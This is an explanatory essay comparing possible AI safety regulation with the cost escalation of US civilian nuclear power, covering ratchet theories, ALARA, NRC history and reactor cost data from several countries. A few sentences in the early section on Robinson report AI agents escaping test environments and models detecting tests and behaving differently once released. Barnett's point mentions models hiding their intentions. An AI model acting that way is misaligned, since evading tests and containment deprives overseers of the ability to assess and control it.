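# Could AI safety regulation repeat the cost escalation of civilian nuclear power?

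## The question and the terms it uses

Civilian nuclear power is the use of controlled fission to generate electricity for the public. In the United States, the inflation-adjusted cost of building a reactor rose several-fold between the 1960s and the 1980s, and utilities almost stopped ordering new ones. Safety regulation grew over the same years. Costs rose less in France and fell in South Korea. Energy economists have long disputed how much of the American rise regulation caused and what the extra spending achieved. People debating artificial intelligence have now taken up the dispute because governments are deciding how to regulate the most capable AI models, and nuclear power is the obvious example of a technology that governments regulated heavily for fear of rare but very large accidents.

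People who compare AI to nuclear power draw opposite lessons from it. Some want AI companies to be as careful as the nuclear industry. Others expect that legally requiring such care will drive up the cost of AI, as they think it did for reactors.

### Nuclear safety as a model

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, after three and a half years there, and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to Newtalk's Chinese-language report *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), he oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models.

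Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He objected that errors become more serious as the technology grows more capable. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) connects this objection to that summer's escapes of AI agents from their test environments. He wanted frontier releases to have layers of redundancy and "careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). According to *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (Hürriyet Daily News), the purpose is to keep an ordinary human mistake from ending in disaster. Robinson also warned that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently once released.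 If so, a single test before launch is weak protection, which strengthens the case for several independent layers.

Constantin reports that OpenAI responded by saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Robinson did not think companies would make AI safe enough on their own. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) summarizes his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, in which he argued for government regulation that gives heavy weight to safety, as in nuclear power or aviation.

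Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, had made a more technical version of the case three years earlier in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023). Khlaaf wrote that nuclear safety engineering assumes small failures compound, so regulators examine every component of a plant separately, from the fuel and software to the concrete, even though no single component could cause a catastrophe. Khlaaf thought AI companies wanted the prestige of the nuclear comparison without the work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for a federal agency to license models above a capability threshold, but had also said that the European Union's AI Act, which is far less strict than the rules for any reactor, would over-regulate. Khlaaf regarded extinction from AI as hypothetical and wanted to apply nuclear methods to existing harms, such as discrimination and cyberattacks.

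Yet Khlaaf opposed a general licence for AI. AI systems run on ordinary hardware and software, so a licensing scheme broad enough to cover them would impede computing in general and restrict its basic tools to a privileged few. One can therefore support the nuclear industry's engineering discipline for AI and still reject its licensing.

### Nuclear regulation as a warning

The opposite lesson, usually stated in one sentence, is that regulation killed nuclear power and should not do the same to AI. The investor Marc Andreessen gave a full version in an interview with Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. As Andreessen tells it, President Nixon called for a thousand new nuclear plants and then created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which approved no new plant for 40 years, so the United States missed its chance at a carbon-free grid.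 Andreessen sees the same "fearmongering" now directed at software, and argues that slowing the AI industry would cause preventable deaths by holding back medical advances.

The argument about forgone benefits deserves an answer even though the history behind it is imprecise. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Gerald Ford signed the act. For decades, the commission continued to license reactors that utilities had already started. New orders did stop, but that alone doesn't show whether the regulator refused to approve reactors or customers no longer wanted to buy them.

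In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) uses the nuclear case to argue about which activities governments choose to restrain. Governments, in Tabarrok's view, care about what happens inside their borders and before the next election. They cracked down on civilian reactors while racing one another to build nuclear weapons, and Tabarrok expects AI regulation to likewise restrain useful products and spare military ones. Tabarrok does not try to show that safety rules drove up the cost of a nuclear plant.

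Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that advocates of AI rules know well that regulation often goes wrong, but want it because they expect an unregulated race to end worse. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the exchange, was less sure that they had thought this through. He had seen little writing on how regulatory capture, in which an industry or faction bends the rules to its own ends, might make AI more dangerous. Much of this disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is without rules, which nobody can settle from the history of reactor costs.

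A writer in The Spectator Australia offered another version, in which the mistake was to regulate a technology as a whole. Governments regulate electricity as an input, industry by industry, whereas in 1946 the United States put one agency in charge of every use of atomic energy. This is close to Khlaaf's complaint about general licences, though the two writers have very different sympathies.

Even people who want more reactors have objected to histories that blame regulation alone. They also cite flattening electricity demand, an industry in which many separate utilities each ordered a few plants and so learned little from one another, and the later deregulation of power markets, which made large projects hard to finance. Some of these critics still give over-regulation a large share of the blame. They object to treating it as the only cause, because only about thirty countries have built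 reactors and the many possible causes are hard to separate.

A literal repeat of nuclear power's cost escalation would require rules for AI that kept changing, interrupted large training runs halfway, and left AI too expensive to compete with human workers. Skilled people would then leave the industry, so repealing the rules could not restart it. Few who cite nuclear power as a warning spell out these steps, which are much less obvious than the general comparison.

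### How an American reactor gets built

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), founded in 1946, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975. According to Just Security, Congress separated the two roles because it wanted a regulator that put safety ahead of speed. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes executive orders from 2025 that placed the NRC's rulemaking under White House oversight and required it to set shorter licensing timelines. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that such pressure, which officials justify partly by the race to build AI, will skew how regulators weigh costs against radiation risk.

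Nearly every American reactor now running needed two permissions, one to build and one to operate. The utility first submitted a preliminary design and safety analysis. The regulator's staff reviewed them, a board held public hearings, and the utility received a construction permit. Engineers finished the design during construction. Near the end, the utility applied for an operating licence, and the regulator reviewed the final design. A company could spend most of the money before it knew whether it would be allowed to run the plant. Since 1989 the rules have also allowed a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction begins.

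A *backfit* is a new requirement that the regulator imposes on a plant that is already approved, under construction or operating. Making a wall thicker costs much more after it has been built than at the design stage. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that new rules in the 1970s sometimes forced builders to tear out finished work.

*ALARA* stands for "as low as reasonably achievable". It requires an operator to keep radiation exposure below the legal limit and then reduce it further wherever that is reasonable. British nuclear operators have a similar duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". A *stopping rule* is a stated test for when a system is safe enough and no further measure is required. ALARA provides one only if somebody defines "reasonable" by setting what a given reduction in exposure is worth. Critics fear that without such a test there will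 be a *regulatory ratchet*, in which governments readily add requirements and seldom remove them, whatever the requirements achieve.

### What a reactor costs

*Overnight cost* is what a plant would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest during construction. Analysts usually give it in dollars per kilowatt of capacity. *Lead time* runs from the start of construction to commercial operation. Delay raises the total cost even when the overnight cost doesn't change. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion, spent evenly over the construction period, and the utility borrows at 8 percent. The utility will owe about $6.1 billion when the plant opens if construction takes five years, and about $7.5 billion if it takes ten. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the newest American reactors, cost about $35 billion in all, or some $15,700 per kilowatt. Pielke puts their overnight cost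 at roughly $10,800 per kilowatt.

In the United States, construction times and overnight costs both rose steeply, although the industry had expected plants to get cheaper with practice. Plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, and by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. In 2010 dollars, overnight cost rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants that came into service after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. These numbers come from Pielke, who draws on a cost history by Lovering and colleagues. The $11,000 is best read as the expensive end of the range, since in the same data the median cost of plants finished after the accident was 2.8 times that of plants finished before it.

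That expectation has a standard formula:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how quickly cost falls as output accumulates. Doubling cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the *learning rate*, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 6 percent, cost falls to 94 percent of its previous level each time output doubles. A country that goes from 10 reactors to 40 doubles its output twice, so its cost falls to 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88 percent of its starting level. If cost rises with output, *b* and the learning rate are both negative. At a learning rate of minus 6 percent, the same two doublings raise cost to about 112 percent of its starting level.

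The formula describes a trend, not its causes. Stricter rules, larger designs and less experienced crews could each turn the rate negative. The rate also depends on what counts as output. Research that Pielke summarizes finds that learning happens within a firm and a design, and that little of it spreads across the industry. A country that has built a hundred reactors to dozens of designs may therefore have doubled its output of any one design only a few times. *Standardization* means building the same design repeatedly, ideally with the same firms and crews, so that learning can accumulate.

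### What an AI safety regime can demand

A *frontier AI model* is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at present. Its developer trains it on large numbers of specialized chips, then offers it to users or, in some cases, publishes it for others to run. An *AI safety regime* is the set of laws, standards, tests, audits and liability rules meant to prevent serious harm from such models.

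The demands vary widely in how much they burden developers. A government can require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computers, and to report the results and any later accidents. It can require an outside auditor to check those reports. It can make developers pay for harm and let them choose their own precautions. Or it can require a licence to train or release a model above some threshold. A release must wait for a late licence but not necessarily for a late report, so licensing could bring something like a reactor's lead time to the AI industry.

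Regulators may also ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Kokotajlo's minimum proposal, in the exchange with Tabarrok, came close to this. Companies would disclose what their internal systems can do, write down the goals and constraints those systems are supposed to have, and justify the claims in public. His maximum proposal was a single United Nations project in which member countries would vote on each major training run. Because these proposals range from requiring documents to abolishing the private frontier industry, a cost estimate for "AI regulation" means little unless it specifies the rules.

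### When AI regulation would follow the pattern

Rising costs alone would not show that AI had repeated the nuclear experience. AI regulation follows the pattern, in the sense used from here on, only if four conditions hold together:

1. The cost of compliance per model rises steeply.
2. The rules cause the rise.
3. The added cost exceeds the value of the added safety.
4. Useful activity shrinks as a result.

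The burden of compliance is usually better measured as a share of a developer's spending than in dollars. If a developer's safety spending doubles while its training spending grows tenfold, the dollar amount rises but the share falls. It is harder to determine how much safety spending regulation causes. Companies also test models to protect their customers and reputations, and they would do that testing without any law, so only the additional spending counts as a cost of regulation.

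The comparison with safety is the hardest, because the harm that matters most may never have happened. For example, if a hypothetical rule cost $100 million per model and developers released ten models a year, it would cost $1 billion a year. Against a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, the rule would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of an unprecedented event, so people who agree on the cost can still disagree about the rule, as Kokotajlo and Andreessen would.

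Only a reduction in useful activity counts as a loss. Robinson wants releases to slow down, and postponing a launch because the model is dangerous is not a loss in this sense, whereas it is a loss if a hospital goes without a harmless diagnostic tool because its maker cannot afford the paperwork. The rules must also have caused the reduction. The popular account of nuclear power is weakest on this point, because utilities had other reasons to cancel plants.

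## Why safety rules might tighten without limit

Any regulator adds requirements as it learns about a technology. Regulation becomes a ratchet only if there is also a reason to keep adding requirements after new ones are no longer worth their cost, and a reason to keep the old ones. Writers on nuclear power have proposed several mechanisms for this, which differ on when rules tighten and what would stop the tightening.

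### Blame for accidents, no credit for benefits

Suppose an official must decide whether to approve a reactor that would replace a coal plant. Cleaner air would save 20 lives a year. The reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, which is an expected loss of 0.1 lives a year. Approval would save 200 times as many lives as it would be expected to take. But nobody can identify the 20 people saved, so nobody thanks the official for saving them, whereas an accident would bring hearings and might end the official's career. This makes asking for another study easier to defend than approving the reactor.

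Fear of blame explains why a standard might be too strict, but not by itself why it would keep getting stricter. An official who feared blame equally every year would set one cautious standard and leave it there. Standards keep tightening when the same fear affects decisions about individual rules. Adding a rule after a scare looks responsible, while removing one exposes the official to blame for whatever goes wrong later, even if the rule would not have prevented it. If this is the mechanism, we would expect regulators to be strictest where people can easily trace harm to an approval, and to relax rules mainly when the benefits lost become just as visible, as in a blackout.

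The NRC is an imperfect example because, as Linda Cohen observed in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, critics blamed it for falling reactor orders and rising costs as well as for safety failures. Still, complaints about cost were probably less dangerous to its officials than a meltdown.

### When "reasonable" means "affordable"

Jack Devanney, a reactor developer and fierce critic of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), blames the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") standard, which he says sets no fixed acceptable level of radiation exposure. An agency that follows it has no reason of its own to stop tightening its rules, so Devanney argues in *The NRC Swarm* that the only limit is the price at which utilities would give up on reactors and buy something else.

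Suppose a nuclear plant can produce electricity at a cost of 60, while electricity from coal costs 100. The regulator proposes a safety measure that adds 5. The operator can afford it, so the regulator calls it reasonable. The regulator can apply the same reasoning to each further measure until the nuclear plant's electricity also costs 100. If engineers then cut construction costs by 10, the regulator can require another 10 of safety spending. If the cost of electricity from coal rises to 130, safety spending can raise the nuclear plant's cost to 130 too.

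Now give the regulator a list of four possible measures, with invented costs and benefits:

| Measure | Added cost | Units of risk averted | Cost per unit | Plant cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra shielding | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 65 |
| Remote handling tools | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 70 |
| Second filter | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 80 |
| Third filter | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 100 |

If affordability is the test, the operator must adopt all four measures. Suppose instead that the government values each unit of risk averted at 1. The operator would then add the shielding and the handling tools but not the filters, and the plant would cost 70. This would avert 30 of the 42 units of risk for a quarter of what all four measures would cost. The price of coal would no longer matter, so the plant would still cost 70 even if coal cost 200. If the government valued each unit at 2, the operator would also add the second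 filter, and the plant would cost 80.

Devanney's evidence is that nuclear costs rose along with fossil fuel prices. He quotes a history by Bupp and Derian, in which coal seemed roughly competitive with nuclear power at 25 to 30 cents per million British thermal units in 1970, and still seemed so in 1976 at about four times that price. The pattern has other possible explanations. High coal and oil prices let utilities continue with expensive reactors they would otherwise have cancelled, and inflation was raising the cost of all construction. Costs also rose past the supposed limit. Bernard Cohen (1990), in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, found that the newest reactors had become so expensive that burning coal was cheaper.

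### The reply from NRC practice

Under the NRC's legal definition of ALARA, operators must consider "the economics of improvements in relation to benefits" to public health and safety, as well as affordability. Since 1975 the agency has also had a number for that comparison, based on the person-rem, a unit of collective radiation dose. One person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a thousandth of a rem received by each of a thousand people.

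The NRC's own history of the dollar value it places on averting one person-rem of radiation exposure begins with hearings in 1974 on routine releases from reactors. Published estimates ranged from $10 to $980. The commissioners found no consensus and adopted an interim value of $1,000, higher than any estimate they had. In 1995 the agency replaced it, for most purposes, with $2,000. It multiplied the value of a statistical life, then $3 million, by the estimated health risk from one person-rem, 7.3 in 10,000, and rounded the result. In 2022 the same method, with a value of $9 million and a cancer death risk of 5.8 in 10,000, gave $5,200 in 2014 dollars.

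These figures do not seem to show a standard that only tightens. Adjusted for consumer prices, the 1995 value was about 30 percent lower than the original $1,000, and the 2022 value is less than 20 percent higher. The rule on routine releases still used $1,000 in 2022, after inflation had cut its real value by more than four-fifths.

That rule works much like the example with the four measures. Below certain very low doses, a utility need not add equipment that would cost more than $1,000 for each person-rem it averts among people living within 50 miles. A filter that cost $200,000 a year and averted 50 person-rem would cost $4,000 per person-rem, so the utility could leave it out. The NRC's 1995 review describes how its staff also applied the $1,000 limit to bigger projects when they screened possible protections against severe accidents at the Limerick and Comanche Peak plants. They looked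 more closely at any that came within a factor of ten of passing, and in the end required no design changes.

The dollar value meant that ALARA was not always open-ended, but it had a limited effect on nuclear regulation. The 1995 review found that it had made little difference even to the waste systems it was written for, because a tenfold change in the value would barely have altered their design. The general ALARA rule for operators contains no dollar figure, and power companies were voluntarily paying more than $1,000 to avert a person-rem, partly because a worker who reaches the dose limit has to be replaced. Many of the NRC's analyses included no estimate of the person-rem averted. Most importantly, a requirement that the NRC considers necessary for "adequate protection" of the public does not have to pass a cost-benefit test. A regulator under pressure can therefore avoid the test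 by classing a measure as necessary.

Devanney's argument also faces the difficulty that the general ALARA rule covers radiation from normal operation. Thicker walls and backup cooling systems guard against accidents, and the NRC requires them under other rules. If open-ended standards raised construction costs, ALARA in the strict sense can be only part of the explanation.

### Accidents add rules and quiet years do not remove them

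Accidents can also make rules accumulate. When an accident exposes a weakness, the public demands a response, and the regulator writes a rule against that weakness and applies it to every plant. No comparable event prompts the regulator to remove a rule, because a year without accidents can always be credited to the rules.

In *Nuclear Power, Risk, and Retroactivity*, Hammond explains why reactors are especially exposed to tightening safety rules. People dread radiation far more than most hazards, and a single disaster stigmatizes the industry worldwide, so theories of risk perception predict hasty, inefficient overregulation after an accident. Hammond thinks procedural safeguards can counter this tendency. The rules issued after Three Mile Island fit the pattern. They called for a formal study of accident probabilities, stronger containment structures and better control of hydrogen, which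 had built up inside the damaged reactor. According to the power industry magazine article *Regulatory ratchet clicks, nukes are abandoned*, the rules affected 11 planned plants, only five of which were still going ahead.

Safety rules can accumulate even when no accident prompts them. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* describes industry committees that revised their engineering codes as often as every six months. The codes tended to get stricter because the committees eventually adopted any stronger form of construction that proved possible, and the process didn't require anyone to ask whether the previous version was good enough. The government gave some of these codes the force of law.

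### Cohen's "regulatory ratcheting"

Bernard Cohen, a physicist who favoured nuclear power, gave the best-known account of the ratchet and attributed it mainly to public fear. In his account, Americans grew worried about reactors in the early 1970s, and the regulator responded in the only way it could, by requiring more safety equipment. Between the early and late 1970s, the steel in a plant of a given output rose by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the electrical cable by 36 percent. The agency kept early requirements even when experience showed they were stricter than necessary.

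Cohen concluded that ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a plant, not counting inflation. In his calculation, the real price of labour and materials roughly doubled, and the increase in project length from 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980 roughly doubled the total again.

Neither doubling can be confidently attributed to regulation alone. Delay was so expensive because interest and inflation were high. In the estimates Cohen used, an 8-year project begun in 1973, with 4 percent inflation, cost 1.45 times its price without delay, while a 12-year project begun in 1980, with 12 percent inflation, cost 3.2 times. Much of the difference is inflation, which Cohen meant to exclude. In 1987, the best-run projects spent $660 per kilowatt on labour, compared with a median of $1,520. Cohen took this as a sign that changing rules during construction did more damage than strict rules as such. He may well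 be right, but the gap could also reflect differences in management. The fourfold figure is better read as an upper estimate of regulation's effect on cost.

Cohen also argued that the tightening had no scientific basis. Regulators from 1967 to 1973 had considered their plants safe enough, and later research was mostly reassuring. For example, it found that emergency cooling worked better than expected. He thought a regulator guided by evidence would have loosened some rules and tightened others.

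### More reactors, stricter rules

The energy analyst Charles Komanoff gave a reason to tighten safety rules even without bad news about any reactor. The public cares about the total number of accidents, which grows with the number of plants if each plant stays as safe as before.

If *N* plants each have a yearly accident probability *p*, the expected number of accidents per year is *N* × *p*. Ten plants with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each will have one accident per century on average, and a hundred will have one per decade. To get back to one per century, the regulator must cut each plant's probability to 1 in 10,000 for a hundred plants, or 1 in 40,000 for 400. Since the cheapest precautions usually come first, each further cut is likely to cost more than the last.

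According to What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power*, American rules became stricter as plants became larger and more common. Cooper, in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, lists the size of the industry among the reasons for concern about safety. Whether Komanoff's cost data support the connection is a separate statistical question.

Tightening each plant's standard to hold total accidents constant as the fleet grows makes sense if accidents do more than proportional harm as they become frequent. That is plausible for reactors. A country might tolerate one meltdown in a century but close every plant after the third in thirty years, so each new reactor puts all the others at risk. Without this disproportionate harm, ten accidents per century might be acceptable for a hundred plants if one was acceptable for ten, because the larger fleet produces ten times as much electricity. A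 fixed value per unit of risk averted would then give every plant the same standard, however many there were. Research costs also support tightening as the fleet grows, since a safety study that is too expensive for ten plants may be cheap when a hundred can use it. On this view, tightening should follow the growth of the fleet and stop when the fleet stops growing.

### Regulators that are too weak, or that swing back and forth

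A rival theory holds that industry captures its regulator. Companies have a large stake in each decision and the public a small one, so over time officials come to see things as the companies do. The AEC was vulnerable to capture from the start because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC's history of the period concludes that the AEC's promotional and military duties gradually damaged its credibility on safety.

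The NRC, too, sometimes failed to enforce its safety standards. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled emergency cooling systems, the agency issued fire rules in 1980. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2008) reported that 17 reactors relied on a cable wrapping that was supposed to resist fire for an hour but failed a test after 13 minutes. The NRC had known since 1994 that the material did not meet its standards and had not enforced them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53* recounts that Congress's auditors similarly found that the agency had let long-standing safety problems go unfixed.

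Industry can capture a regulator even as the regulator's rules ratchet upward. Rules may accumulate on paper while inspectors go easy on plants already running, so that the burden falls on whoever wants to build a new one. Existing firms might like that. Devanney, who has no sympathy for the usual supporters of capture theory, complains that an NRC licence protects its holder from competitors.

Others expect cycles in which rules tighten after accidents and loosen when energy is scarce or the government is in a hurry. The push since 2025 to speed up the NRC looks like a loosening phase, and the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University warns of "regulatory whiplash" if the reforms cause the agency to lose its independence and public trust. So governments can loosen nuclear rules when they want to. This refutes the literal claim that rules only ever tighten, although half a century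 of tightening would have been long enough to ruin an industry.

### Could a ratchet hold AI back for decades?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, included nuclear reactors in a project on technologies that societies had strong reasons to use but did not. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, separates countries that embraced nuclear power, such as France, from three kinds that resisted it. Germany chose to phase it out after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Italian voters rejected it in referendums. The United States, the only case that resembles a ratchet, never decided against nuclear power but made new plants too expensive to build.

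Heninger estimated that if better regulation had made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year and prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would bring only a marginal direct saving and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. The $20 difference is a rough assumption, based partly on Devanney's estimates and partly on South Korean construction costs, and the estimate attributes all of it to regulation. Heninger did not settle why the NRC tightened its rules. The agency's incentives may have been badly aligned with building plants, or opponents of nuclear power may have deliberately used regulation to stop construction.

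Later in 2023 Heninger applied the case to AI in an exchange with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that an open-ended legal restriction would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought this could happen through a ratchet like the NRC's, or through a temporary pause that nobody dared to lift. Germany's moratorium after Fukushima, for example, was supposed to last three months. Barnett thought AI was especially prone to this because no known method can prove that a model is safe, especially if the model might hide its intentions. If the law required proof, the pause might last for decades.

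Barnett thought this was dangerous. As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, a ban would have to reach ever smaller actors in every country. Keeping the ban in place long enough would probably require a world government and a police state.

Heninger replied in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) that ordinary regulation can hold back a technology for decades, as it did with American nuclear power. Utilities started almost no new reactors for decades after 1978, while the rest of the economy carried on. Someone told this in advance might have guessed that the cause would be a war or a dictatorship. Innovation clusters in a few places and often does not move when regulation stops it there. Advanced AI also depends on chips from a handful of companies, and progress in training methods would slow once money and talent went elsewhere.

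Heninger and Barnett were closer than this suggests. Heninger noted that Barnett accepted that a ratchet within existing institutions might delay AI by about 50 years, and that the police state Barnett described was meant for a delay of more like 1,000 years. They disagreed more about whether decades without advanced AI would be a disaster.

Readers of Heninger's essay found weaknesses in its argument. One observed that bans on alcohol, drugs and pirated music had failed because people could break them cheaply and in secret, so whether strict AI rules can hold depends largely on whether powerful AI continues to need large, visible data centres. Another pointed out that a reactor takes six to eight years to build and longer to pay for itself, whereas an AI system can earn money within a few years, which gives governments less reason to tolerate strict rules. Heninger answered that governments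 did not yet see AI as very important, citing a British strategy paper that mentioned AI 15 times and nuclear matters 43 times. That answer is much less convincing now that the US government is loosening nuclear regulation partly to support AI.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Two points favour public concern or the growth of the fleet over accidents as the cause of tighter rules. In the estimates that Cohen used, the time from the start of a project to breaking ground doubled from 16 months in 1967 to 32 in 1972, before either the Browns Ferry fire in 1975 or Three Mile Island in 1979. Cohen also thought that the lessons of Three Mile Island added only a few percent to costs. Checking whether requirements kept growing after the number of American reactors levelled off could help separate the two remaining explanations, because Komanoff's logic gives no reason for them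 to do so.

Devanney's theory predicts that when a competing energy source gets cheaper, nuclear regulators will have to relax their rules or lose the industry. American natural gas became much cheaper after 2008, yet the two new Vogtle reactors still cost about $15,700 per kilowatt. Devanney replies that subsidies raised the limit on what nuclear plants could cost. Supporting the theory would then require evidence from several countries that nuclear costs track the competitor's price plus the subsidy.

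Regulators who fear blame would require far more spending to avert a death from a famous hazard than from an obscure one, whereas regulators who used a fixed dollar value per death averted would require similar amounts. Regulatory capture would show up as waivers for old plants and full enforcement for new ones. Strong evidence that regulation tightens and loosens in cycles would be a list of requirements that governments removed, with the dates.

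Safety is the hardest thing to measure. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines why licensing took so much longer in the 1970s and whether the added scrutiny made plants safer. The second question matters more to Komanoff's argument, because a growing fleet justifies stricter rules only if those rules reduce the risk from each plant.

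## Cost histories across countries

If tightening rules made American reactors expensive, countries with steadier rules should have avoided much of the cost increase. Economists have tried to check this by comparing national cost records, but they disagree about the records.

### The United States and France

For years the debate relied on data from two countries, the United States and France. In 2007 Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman published a reactor-by-reactor history of American costs that included interest during construction. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) compared their results with new figures for France. American reactors had taken 108 months to build on average, compared with 76 months for French ones. The most expensive American reactors had cost nearly $14,000 per kilowatt in 1994 dollars.

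France seemed to have done everything right to control costs. It built 58 reactors, all of the pressurized water type, starting from a proven American design by Westinghouse. The state-owned utility Électricité de France (EDF) ordered them in batches and managed construction with its own engineers. EDF's head, Marcel Boiteux, told engineers to save clever improvements for the next series, because "right now, we change nothing". Safety rules were also stable, and Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which the regulators acted independently of the state bodies that ran the programme.

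French reactor costs rose anyway. Grubler's best estimate is that they went from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974 to 14,500 for the last four reactors, in 1998 francs, or roughly 3.5 times. The cost of each reactor was still secret, so he estimated it from yearly spending on the whole programme. He took each reactor's start and completion dates, assumed that spending on it built up to a peak and then tailed off, and worked out how much capacity EDF had in effect built each year. He then divided each year's spending by that capacity. Across 24 versions with different assumptions, the increase ranged from 3 to 4.2 times.

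Grubler blamed the rising cost of French reactors on design changes. EDF moved to larger reactors, replaced American components with French ones, and finally built an entirely French model, the N4, which had serious technical faults. EDF wanted more output per reactor, the manufacturers wanted French parts, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted technological leadership. EDF also stretched out the last projects to keep skilled workers employed, because France had ordered more reactors than it needed. Grubler thought safety improvements had added little to the cost.

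Grubler thought these decisions reflected a general tendency for engineers to make a technology as large as a reactor more complex as they gain experience with it, which adds more to costs than the experience saves. He called this "negative learning" and suspected that it was inherent in the technology. If he was right, American costs would have risen considerably under any regulator.

### The French accounts reopened

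In 2012 France's national audit office, the Cour des Comptes, published what EDF had spent on each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) found that Grubler's estimates were accurate for the early reactors but much too high for the late ones. Overnight cost rose about 1.5 times between the first pair and the last. The table averages Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's figures by design and adds Grubler's construction times.

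| Design | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Mean construction time (months) | Average overnight cost (2010 euros per kilowatt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 870 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 1,070 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 1,120 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 1,220 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 126 | 1,440 |

The figure of 1.5 depends on which reactors one compares. The last pair, at Civaux, cost €1,251 per kilowatt, but the other N4 pair, at Chooz, cost €1,635, almost twice as much as the first French pair. The average cost rose about 65 percent from the first design to the last. Grubler's totals include interest and the auditors' figures do not, which explains some of the remaining gap but not most of it. Even at 8 percent interest, taking ten years to build instead of five raises the total by less than a quarter, which would turn a 65 percent rise into a doubling.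 Grubler's method was also weakest for the 1990s, when EDF was building so few reactors that a small error in allocating the spending made a large difference.

Most of the French cost increase came with changes of design. In each of the three larger designs, the first pair of reactors cost more than any later pair, as one would expect if builders were learning. The 900-megawatt reactors show no such pattern. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated that each completed reactor of a given type was associated with a cost about 0.6 percent lower for the next one of that type, while experience with French reactors in general was associated with higher costs. The small learning effect deserves some caution. They had data on only 29 pairs, and an ordinary regression could not separate the effects of reactor size, construction time and total experience, which all rose together, so they had to combine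 the variables statistically.

They also found that reactors with fewer unplanned outages and automatic shutdowns had cost more to build. This fits poorly with Grubler's view that safety contributed little to the cost increase, though the later reactors may have been both more reliable and more expensive for unrelated reasons.

### Seven countries

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) thought that economists had drawn a universal rule from too few countries. The main studies of the United States and France covered 26 percent of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. They gathered overnight costs for 349 reactors, 58 percent of all those ever built, in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. According to Pielke, they adjusted each country's costs for inflation in its own currency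 and then converted them to dollars at 2010 exchange rates, so that currency swings would not look like changes in construction cost.

Kemp and Van Doren (2022) summarize how reactor costs changed in several countries in *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change*. In the United States, costs fell among the early demonstration reactors and the "turnkey" plants begun between 1964 and 1967, which manufacturers sold complete at a fixed price. Costs then rose by 190 percent across 48 reactors that utilities started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They rose by another 50 to 200 percent across the 51 reactors finished after the accident. Costs also fell and then rose in France, Canada and West Germany, but by smaller amounts. Kemp and Van Doren read the data for Japan, India and South Korea as showing that costs stayed level or fell slightly.

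That reading is too favorable to Japan. In *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, an interview by Reimers (2016), Lovering listed Japan among the countries with rising costs.

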